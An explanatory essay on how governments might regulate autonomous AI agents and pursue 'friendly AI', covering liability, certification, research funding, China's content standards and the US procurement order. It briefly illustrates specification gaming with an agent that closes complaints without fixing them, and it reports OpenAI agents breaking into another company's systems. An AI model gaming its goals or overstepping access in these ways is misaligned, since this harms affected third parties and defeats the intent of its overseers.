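# How governments can regulate autonomous AI agents and make friendly AI a goal of public policy

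## What AI agents and friendly AI are, and what tools governments have

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as web browsers, program code and online accounts. People use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders, often on computers and in markets that belong to somebody else. Governments therefore have to decide who is responsible for what an agent does. Some legislators and scholars want the law to go further and make agents serve human interests. This aim goes back to "friendly AI", an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in the early 2000s.

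### An agent at work

Suppose a traveller asks for a trip to Lyon in time for a meeting on Thursday, for less than €300. A chatbot suggests an itinerary for the traveller to book, while an agent also makes the bookings. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also uses travel planning to distinguish the two. The agent checks the traveller's calendar and finds that the meeting starts at ten. It splits the goal into a train on Wednesday evening and a room near the station, and searches a booking site for both. The train it picks sells out before the payment goes through. The agent reads the error message, finds a later train and checks that the new total is still less than €300. It then pays with the card on file, adds the trip to the calendar and sends the traveller a short message with two booking numbers.

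The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as a loop of gathering context, taking an action, observing the outcome and starting again. Conventional automation has no such loop. A script that buys the same ticket every Monday follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, and fails when the train sells out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adopts a definition in which a language model (the kind of AI that also powers chatbots) determines an agent's actions, their order and their number while the task is running. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands over. This is awkward for regulators because the traveller asked for a trip, but not for any of the particular things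 the agent did to arrange it.

The line between agents and chatbots is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, separates the two by tool use and by memory that lasts between sessions, but chatbots can gain tools too. For example, ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive once the user switches on a Drive tool, or supplies a browser tool and a login (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Tools and logins determine what an agent can do, its "action space". How much it does without asking depends on how it has been configured. The same model can wait for approval at every step in one office and run overnight without asking in another, and a rule based only on the model will not account for this difference.

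Researchers usually grade autonomy on a scale. *ASTELD* borrows one with five levels, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system that operates with no human oversight. OpenClaw, a current agent, ranks as high as level four on this scale. Most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

### How long agents run, and who uses them

How long an agent runs is a different measure from how large a job it can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports running time for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of work between a human message and the next stop lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

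How large a job AI agents can complete depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These are a developer's estimates about its own staff's tasks, but they concern real work. The better-known measure is the "time horizon" from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's chance of success falls to one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long human experts need for each task in a test suite, then fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from the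 time horizon greatly overstate what agents manage on messy real tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislature that set a threshold in hours of autonomous work would have to specify which measure of hours it meant.

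*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, although the company's own model classified the actions without information about what happened further downstream. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A law that required human approval for every step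 would conflict with how these people supervise agents, and might lead them to approve actions without reading them.

### Friendly AI and the specification problem

Yudkowsky used "friendly AI" as a technical term for a very advanced AI whose goals reliably serve human interests, regardless of whether its manner is pleasant. He wanted designers to build friendliness in from the start, and also to assume that their design had flaws and that the system would change as it learned. Good rules at launch were therefore not enough for him, because the goals had to remain good as the system changed itself.

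Researchers today mostly speak of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers, its users or society intend. The term applies to a booking agent as much as to a superintelligence. It does not specify whose intentions count, so an agent that competently runs a fraud for its user is well aligned with that user but is not friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

Both ideas run into the specification problem, which is the difficulty of stating an aim precisely enough to build it into a system or test for it. For example, a city office might tell an agent to reduce the number of open complaints to zero by Friday. The agent could do this by marking every complaint as closed. If the office then required that each complainant receive a reply first, the agent could send everyone the same two sentences. It would have followed both instructions exactly without getting the residents'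 potholes fixed.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by not writing the values down. Under his proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", an early AI would study people and work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, wherever their wishes converged. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the technology journal *The New Atlantis*, objected that theories of friendly AI only work given great powers of prediction, plus certainty and consensus about how to value the outcomes. On their view, more computing power would not help, because the missing part is agreement. A legislature can settle disagreements roughly by voting, but a vote does not produce a test that an engineer can run on an agent, and the complaints office had no disagreement about its aim.

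### Loyalty, lawfulness and general benefit

"Serving human interests" covers at least three demands. A policy may require an agent to be loyal to its user, to obey the law, or to benefit people in general. One action often satisfies all three, as with the train to Lyon, but they can conflict, as in the following case.

A saver lets an agent manage her shares and read her email. One morning it finds a confidential message from her employer, whose shares she holds, about a heavy loss that the company will announce next week. Loyalty, taken narrowly, tells the agent to sell at once. The law on insider dealing forbids it. Now take the email away and suppose that the loss is already public. Selling is loyal and lawful, and it may still do damage. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data and similar models can converge on the same strategy without any collusion, and that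 the resulting herd can move a market fast enough to threaten it. People who never used an agent lose money as well. (Reed and colleagues also write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, which any bank run disproves. Their point about speed doesn't need it.)

The three demands differ in how hard they are to check. A user can often notice disloyalty and complain, and a court or regulator can at least compare an agent's conduct with statutes and cases to check lawfulness. General benefit is the hardest to check, because the agent in the example cannot tell from its own orders that it has joined a stampede. Someone has to watch the whole market, which suggests that this demand fits a regulator better than the instructions of any single agent.

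### The people a rule can bind

An agent has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose, so in practice rules have to bind people and organisations. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer puts it to work, as a travel company does when it connects an agent to a booking system. The user sets the goal. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's actions who didn't ask for them, such as the hotel in Lyon. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that runs an agent for its own staff is both deployer and user. The names vary from law to law. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and some US bills call the deployer an "operator".

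Rules mostly protect third parties, but they can also burden them. Reed and colleagues cite the United Nations' model law on automated contracting, which holds the user of a contracting system to its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, a hotel that receives forty identical bookings from one traveller would have reason to ask whether the traveller meant to make them all.

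Choosing whom to hold responsible is difficult because none of the parties knows enough. The developer knows the model's limitations and typical failures, but not how people will use it. The deployer adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, but is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The user understands the task but may not know the model's limitations. Some risks arise only when the parts interact. Reed and colleagues take from earlier work the principle that a party can sensibly answer for harm only if it both knows about the risk and can control it. With an agent, one company may have the knowledge and another the control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, and divide further responsibility according to what each of the others contributed, knew and could have prevented.

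### The instruments

Governments have the same problem of knowledge, and each instrument makes a different demand on them.

| Instrument | What it does | What the government has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Pays for work on safer agents | Which projects are promising, or who can judge them |
| Technical standards | Set a common way to build or test agents | What good practice is, in enough detail to write down |
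| Disclosure | Makes companies publish or report facts about their systems | Which facts matter, and whether the reports are true |
| Audits | Send an independent evaluator to examine a model or its developer | What to look for, and whether the evaluator saw enough |
| Certification or licensing | Attaches approval, or permission to operate, to passing a test | How a safe agent behaves, including in situations nobody has tried |
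| Registration | Lists agents and the people behind them | Which agents exist and who runs them |
| Liability | Makes someone pay for harm | What happened, who caused it and often what care was reasonable |
| Procurement conditions | Attach terms to what the state buys | What the state wants from an agent, and whether it got it |
| Power to halt | Lets an authority order a system to stop | That something is going wrong, while there is still time, and who can stop it |

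Registration requires the least knowledge and achieves the least on its own, while certification requires the most knowledge. Scholars have proposed both public funding and certification for friendly AI, and both require someone to be able to tell whether an AI is friendly.

Audits can give a government knowledge it lacks, provided the evaluator can obtain that knowledge and pass it on. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning. Mother Jones pointed out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that evaluators get this kind of access at the company's discretion,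 and contrasted this with the independence standards for bank examiners.

A more basic weakness of a power to halt is that it works only if the person who receives the order can carry it out. *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (The National, 2026) reports a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, in which only 10% thought their organisation could reliably find and contain a problem agent within one to two hours. Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned the survey, so the result should be treated with some caution, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most organisations would be unable to comply quickly.

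### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers distinguish rules that apply before harm from rules that apply after it. Licensing applies before harm, because the developer must satisfy the authority before anyone uses the system. Liability applies afterwards, when a court steps in because someone has suffered a loss, though the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Some tools can apply both before and after harm, such as a disclosure law that requires test results before release and incident reports afterwards. An authority might also halt a system either in response to a warning or during an accident.

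Rules meant to prevent harm require regulators to predict it. For self-driving cars, regulators tend to rely on testing and certification before use, which is manageable because everyone knows what the car is for. An AI agent can be used for many kinds of tasks, so testing how it books trains reveals little about how it will handle a bank account.

Rules that apply after harm depend instead on explaining what happened, and Reed and colleagues describe several obstacles to this. An agent's behaviour may be impossible to reproduce, and a model's account of its own reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. One failure is also a poor guide to whether the same agent, or a similar one, will fail again. Companies may have a reason to monitor their agents less carefully, because monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against them. These obstacles all help the defendant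 under negligence, where liability depends on a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must still show which agent did the damage.

Compensation also comes too late for some losses. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible. Checks in advance are easiest to justify for these actions. For the rest, a government can more readily let people use agents and require compensation for any harm afterwards, provided the law already establishes who must pay. That question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

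## Early proposals to fund or certify friendly AI

People proposed public policies for friendly AI well before AI systems could do everyday tasks on their own. Yudkowsky wanted governments to stay uninvolved, but two American legal writers disagreed. One wanted the state to fund research, and the other wanted it to certify safe systems and adjust liability based on certification. Governments could not define friendly AI, and much of the disagreement was about what they could usefully do without a definition.

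### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected the most advanced AI projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to get friendliness right. He argued that a government review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects. He also expected legislators to favor rules that sounded unbreakable, such as the laws that bind Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He thought such restraints missed the point, because an AI that has stopped wanting to be friendly is already a failure.

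Yudkowsky's objection about proof has lasted better. Guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint so that a copying error would scramble it, and an inspector can check for that fairly easily. With more effort, an inspector could check whether an AI project had used particular design features. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether the programmers had deceived themselves about the values they were teaching the AI. He compared a friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. Such a law could make a programmer who didn't understand the idea write code that only looked modular. He concluded that no law could be both verifiable in court and enough to guarantee a friendly AI.

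That may well be true, but regulation can be useful without providing a guarantee. Aviation rules can't ensure that every plane lands safely, but they are worth having if they make crashes rarer. Yudkowsky's demand for a guarantee makes sense only if a single failure could be fatal, a premise he made explicit in a 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk. He wrote that legislation could require researchers to report their friendliness strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. Some mistakes would still get through, which might be tolerable as long as most AIs were friendly and no single AI could cause a global catastrophe. He thought a single AI probably could, because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, after which the first system to cross some threshold would determine the outcome for everyone. In that case one group has to get friendliness right at the first attempt,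 and he considered it far easier to raise $100 million for such a group than to bring about worldwide political change.

That premise doesn't hold for the agents now in use, because people are still there to investigate and sue when one goes wrong. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore doesn't rule out laws about them. US states have since passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, and legislators have proposed bills on liability for damage.

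### Grants in place of rules

Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, preferred "selective support", which meant trying to speed up the technology it favored. Supporters could start on this without first winning political power. The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, wanted similar support funded by the US government. He read the institute as recommending that the state take a hands-off approach, and thought public money could give friendly AI the momentum to beat less friendly versions.

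McGinnis reached this position by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that bans would fail because countries want the military advantages of AI, and because inspectors can't find research that somebody can do in a garage. Detailed rules would fail because the government doesn't know what requirements a friendly AI project should meet. A prize would be hard to set up because nobody could define clearly what would count as winning. He therefore proposed the method used by the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would read competing proposals and choose among them. The programme would start small and cheap, and would grow once there was evidence that it advanced the goals of friendly AI.

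This design is attractive because reviewers don't need a full definition of friendliness. They only have to judge which proposals are more promising, and if they choose badly, the state loses a grant. But when the programme's managers ask for more money, they will need a way to measure friendliness to show that they have advanced it, and McGinnis's case for grants rests on the government not having one. The programme would probably grow on its researchers' reputation instead, which is a reasonable basis for funding science but poor evidence that AI has become safer.

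McGinnis also intended his panels to speed up AI in general. They would choose projects designed "both to advance AI" and to supply safeguards. He hoped that friendly AI with a head start in computing power could help contain other kinds, and that AI would help governments judge the risks of new technologies such as nanotechnology. The plan therefore depends on safeguards keeping pace with capability. Yudkowsky's 2001 text gives a reason to doubt that they will by default, because more computing power makes AI easier to build but doesn't obviously make friendliness easier to work out. On that view, it is sensible to fund work on friendliness early but risky to fund projects whose main product is more capable AI.

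In a grant application, safety research is hard to separate from research that makes agents more commercially valuable. Research that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files makes it both safer and easier to sell. Research into detecting when an agent conceals something from its user probably has less commercial value. A grant panel worried about speeding up AI development could favour research on detection and leave basic reliability to the companies that profit from it, though it would be guessing about what companies will do without public funding.

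James Barrat, author of *Our Final Invention*, proposed a public-private partnership in which AI makers would share ideas about security. He modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but with corporations as partners. He also urged researchers to hold a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for work with recombinant DNA. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, whereas McGinnis had pointed out that there are many routes to advanced AI and few of them need conspicuous facilities. A forum for sharing ideas would avoid this problem because it would not involve inspections, but for the same reason it could not check what AI makers do.

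### A certificate that changes liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) was more hopeful about regulation than McGinnis, partly because large corporations were doing a growing share of AI development, and regulators can find them more easily than people working in garages. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would use liability for damages to push companies towards certification.

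Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Under one early proposal, the legislature would already have set the general aim of AI that is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. A new agency staffed by AI specialists would have defined AI, with the legislature's approval, and published the standards for a certificate.

The company would test its agent in a closed environment under the agency's rules and then apply for certification. It would have to submit the complete source code, the test results, and a description of every hardware and software environment used in testing. Agency staff would run their own tests. They could certify the agent for general use, or only for certain settings or with certain safety procedures. They could review later versions more quickly.

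The company could also sell the agent without certification, since the agency would have no power to ban it. If a certified agent sent a large payment to a fraudster, the victim would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the agent was uncertified, strict liability would apply. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that the victim could recover the full loss from any company in the chain, from the developer to the operator, and that company would then have to pursue the others for their share.

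Scherer wanted an agency to judge safety because courts see a technology only through individual disputes. A trial about one ruinous investment reveals little about a financial AI that has made money for its user overall. Courts would still establish facts and divide responsibility, which they do well. He expected many disputes about whether the system that caused the damage was still the version the agency had certified. A judge would hold a pretrial hearing to determine at what point it had been modified. Companies that handled the certified version would keep their protection, and those responsible after the modification would face strict liability.

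### A firm with too little to lose

A company's decision to certify an agent depends on the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. Using invented figures, suppose certifying the invoice agent costs $2 million and the agent has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm. Without a certificate, the company is strictly liable and expects to pay $5 million in damages. With one, a careful company pays the $2 million and owes no damages, so certifying saves $3 million. If victims could prove negligence in one case out of five, the certified company would expect to pay $1 million in damages, and certifying would still save $2 million.

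Now suppose the company has only $100 million to lose. It can't pay more than it has, so its expected cost without a certificate falls to 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. A certificate still costs $2 million, so the company does better without one. At these prices, a certificate saves money only for a company with more than $200 million in assets. The smaller company's agent is as dangerous as the larger one's, but other people now bear $4 million of the $5 million in expected harm.

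The small company's decision to decline certification can be bad for everyone else. If the testing and repairs needed for a certificate halved the chance of disaster, they would cost $2 million and prevent $2.5 million in expected harm, but the company would still decline.

Scherer's joint and several liability solves part of this problem. If a wealthy bank deploys the small company's uncertified agent, victims can claim from the bank. After the developer has paid its entire $100 million, the bank still owes $400 million, and a 1% chance of owing that is an expected cost of $4 million. Paying for the certificate itself or buying a different agent would cost the bank less. This works only if another liable party has money, so a small developer that sells to other small firms escapes most of the pressure to certify its agent.

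Scherer also proposed a compensation fund, financed by agency fees or by Congress, to pay successful claimants when every company behind a certified system was insolvent. A victim of the small company's uncertified agent would get nothing from the fund, even though the incentive to certify has failed in that case. However, if fees from certified companies covered uncertified agents too, careful firms would be paying for the ones that had avoided certification.

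Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentions as an alternative, deals with the problem more directly. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would charge at least $5 million, however little the company owned. A certificate that halved the risk would take $2.5 million off the premium and be worth buying. But the insurer would have to estimate the 1% risk, which is hard for a new kind of agent with no history of claims, and some conceivable losses are larger than any insurer could pay. Scherer concedes that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, a stricter system may be necessary, like the one for medicines, which nobody may sell until the regulator approves them.

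### What a certifier would have to know

The arithmetic so far depends on a certificate being reliable evidence that an agent is safe. Scherer suggested that the standards might cover the risk of physical harm, mechanisms for human control, and "goal alignment". An examiner can begin to test human control by, for example, ordering the invoice agent to stop halfway through a payment and checking whether it stops. Testing goal alignment raises the specification problem again. Scherer left this to specialists, who can't help much without an agreed test.

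Scherer's testing rules also fit agents badly. To keep experiments from doing damage outside the test, he suggested that the agency might bar tests on networked computers or on systems that can manipulate physical objects. An invoice agent without a network can't reach a bank account or read its email. The company could give it a simulated bank and inbox, but would learn only how it behaves in the simulation. Connecting the agent to real accounts would produce better evidence but would be more dangerous. Scherer would exempt tests that followed the rules from strict liability, so if an agent got out of a compliant test and harmed somebody, the victim would need another ground for a claim, such as negligence.

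A certifier's mistakes would also do more harm than a grant panel's. McGinnis's reviewers would waste public money if they backed a useless project. If Scherer's agency certified a dangerous agent, customers would trust it too much, and anyone it harmed would have the harder task of proving negligence.

The power to limit a certificate's scope is probably the most workable part of the scheme for today's agents. An agency might certify the invoice agent to pay suppliers on an approved list, up to €5,000 at a time, with a person confirming any change of bank details. Examiners could test all of that without deciding whether the agent is friendly. The certificate would cover one job with safeguards, which is far less than the aim of Scherer's statute. Deployers also change their agents' settings all the time, and a change such as giving the agent a new login could take it outside the certificate.

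### What governments now fund

The kind of research that McGinnis wanted governments to fund might eventually give certifiers better tests. The Alignment Project, launched on 30 July 2025, is a close counterpart to his idea. It is an international fund led by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's body for research on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million at launch. According to the UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and in some cases more, and contributions were invited from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the offer also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and venture capital from private funders.

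The fund awarded its first grants on 20 February 2026. By then it had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The government planned a second round for the summer. Canada takes part through a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and four Canadian researchers received funding, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta.

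In a separate British scheme, the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems, such as financial markets and hospitals, from AI failures. The scheme does not address whether AI is friendly, but a hospital that can keep working when its AI fails is safer whatever the AI's goals are.

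In 2023, the US National Science Foundation used a method close to McGinnis's for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme. The programme used the foundation's ordinary peer review, and Open Philanthropy provided part of the money.

The Alignment Project shares McGinnis's preference for competitive grants and a modest start. But while he wanted evidence of progress before any expansion, the British fund grew by about £12 million between its launch and its first awards, as companies and other funders joined, before any of its projects could have produced results. Such evidence might have taken a long time to get, because nobody has the measure of progress that McGinnis's condition requires. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued for urgency at the launch, saying that progress on alignment was too slow compared with the pace of AI development.

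McGinnis also pictured a government programme, whereas OpenAI supplies about a fifth of this fund. OpenAI's money pays for research that the British taxpayer might not have financed, but it also means that a leading AI developer helps fund research that could reflect badly on its products. How much this matters depends on whether the funders have any influence over which projects are chosen.

The stated aim of the British notice is to make future AI systems beneficial, reliable and aligned with human intent. It does not include McGinnis's second aim, advancing AI itself. Some acceleration is still likely, because reliable agents are also better products, but it is no longer a selection criterion.

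Scherer suggested that the state could subsidise safety research and the courts could penalise developers who ignore its results. Suppose a funded project produced a good test for whether an invoice agent can be tricked into paying a fraudster. A developer that skipped the test would find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care. No agency would have to certify anything, but somebody would still have to persuade a judge that the test works.

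## Governments that prescribe an AI's values: China and US federal procurement

Scherer left it to specialists to decide what an AI's goals should be aligned with, but the Chinese and US governments have each settled part of that question themselves. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold the state's official values, and a national standard now sets out how to test whether they do. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Both governments mainly judge what a model writes, which makes sense for a chatbot but is an indirect way to judge an agent.

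### From twelve values to 31 risks

China's "core socialist values" are twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, equality, justice, patriotism and friendliness. (Friendliness here means kindness between citizens and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI".) Article 4 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires people who provide or use these services to uphold the values, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that builds an agent only for its own accounts department.

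No engineer can run a test for harmony. The standard that makes the duty testable, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it into English. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight are violations of core socialist values. They are inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, false and harmful information, and any other content that the law prohibits.
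- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two matter for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. They are grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user.

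The drafters have replaced twelve values to promote with eight risks to avoid. An examiner can mark an answer against a prohibition much more easily than against an ideal, but an answer can avoid all eight risks, as a soup recipe would, without doing anything for justice or equality. The state is testing for a narrower aim than the one in its law, which is one way around the specification problem. The test still requires some judgement, because "false and harmful information" is imprecise and the company being tested has to write its own procedures for recognising each risk.

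### How many wrong answers a passing model may give

A company builds three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month. It then draws a random sample from each and checks the model's answers.

| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass | Failing answers allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks | 100 |
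| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

A model can therefore pass with 130 failing answers to 1,600 questions, or about 8%. The company runs the safe-answer test twice, once with people marking the answers and once with software such as keyword filters. The model has to reach 90% both times.

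The 90% applies to what the model produces before any filtering, so it is less lenient than it sounds. The questions are chosen to touch on the risks, so ordinary users should see a lower failure rate. The company may also put filters between the model and the public, and the standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding risky material. The company has to screen training data too, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the material from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

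The limit on refusals stops a company from complying by having its model decline every political question. Such a model would never say anything forbidden, but it would be useless to anyone with a question about Chinese history. The bank of questions that the model should answer therefore has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

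One weakness is that the pass rates are averages over all the risks. The bank for the safe-answer test needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. Suppose a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on ethnic hatred and a model fails every one of them. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these questions, well below the 100 failures allowed. The model might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank were on ethnic hatred, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and 15 failures are allowed. If the model made few other mistakes, it would probably pass every test despite failing completely on one of the risks that the state cares most about. A minimum score for each risk would fix this but would require a larger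 sample.

It is hard to know how strictly the authorities hold companies to these requirements. The "GB/T" label means that the standard is recommended, and the limits on refusals appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference", although the 90% rate is also in the main text. The standard still matters in practice because it supports the filing procedure for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET doubts whether the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

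### What China added in 2026

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two other central bodies issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. The opinions define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). This is close to the usual technical definition.

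According to the full unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Chinese authorities distinguish three kinds of decisions: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. The user should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent should stay within what the user has authorised.

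For the agent that booked a trip to Lyon, picking a later train might be its own decision and paying might need authorisation. The opinions call for someone to define these boundaries but don't assign any particular decision to a class. A regulator or standards body still has to settle the difficult questions, such as whether a general instruction to spend less than €300 authorises each payment below that sum.

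The other duties are at a similar stage. Agents should comply with the law and "mainstream societal values", and developers should build rules and guardrails into the agents. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the authorities would rely mostly on companies' self-assessments and platforms' rules. The authorities also want to explore registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and record who developed them.

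The opinions set no fines and no compliance date, so they are better read as a programme for officials than as a law that companies can break. Much of the programme promotes the use of agents. Of its 38 items, 19 describe uses, from power grids to court documents, and ten deal with safety, governance and self-regulation. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027. Binding rules may follow, since the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Beijing already has other powers to act against agent companies. Just over two weeks before the opinions appeared, investment regulators blocked a foreign takeover of the agent firm Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it.

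China has binding rules for AI that imitates a person. Five agencies issued them as a joint order on 10 April, and they have been in force since 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the rules. The order covers services offered to the public that simulate someone's personality, thinking and way of communicating to sustain an emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use, as IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains, and may not train models on sensitive personal data from these conversations. The rules also require safety assessments and extra protection for children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

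The order exempts work assistants. An agent that handles a company's invoices therefore falls under May's non-binding opinions rather than July's binding rules, even though it can probably do more financial damage than an AI companion can. The exemption has some logic, since a companion can harm a lonely teenager without access to any tools. But it means China's enforceable rules still mostly cover what an AI says to people.

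### The US order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas such as "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

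The order came after some embarrassing failures, including an image generator that drew popes and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. Wanting a picture of a historical person to look like that person isn't partisan, but the order is harder to apply in less obvious cases. It counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a model why two groups of applicants get different results, and some of the research points to discrimination. Truth-seeking requires the model to report that research with its uncertainties, but a suspicious official might see the same answer as a breach of neutrality. The exception for judgements prompted by the user may cover the answer, but the order doesn't explain how to tell an honest summary from a slanted one.

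The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the principles into contracts for language models and get enough information from the vendor to judge compliance. At a minimum, the vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, help for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies that want more detail can ask about the vendor's bias tests or the standing instructions the vendor gives the model. The order required the budget office to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that training produces) where practicable, and to let vendors comply in different ways.

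There is no national set of test questions and no pass rate. An agency could receive all the required documents and still have little idea whether the model is neutral, particularly because the ban on building in partisan judgements covers only intentional ones. A model that picked up an unintended political slant from its training data might not breach the ban.

The order has no expiry date, so it continues to bind agencies unless a president revokes it or a court sets it aside. A later president could also keep the word "neutrality" but change the examples, which might make the same model less acceptable.

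### A market-entry test and a purchasing condition

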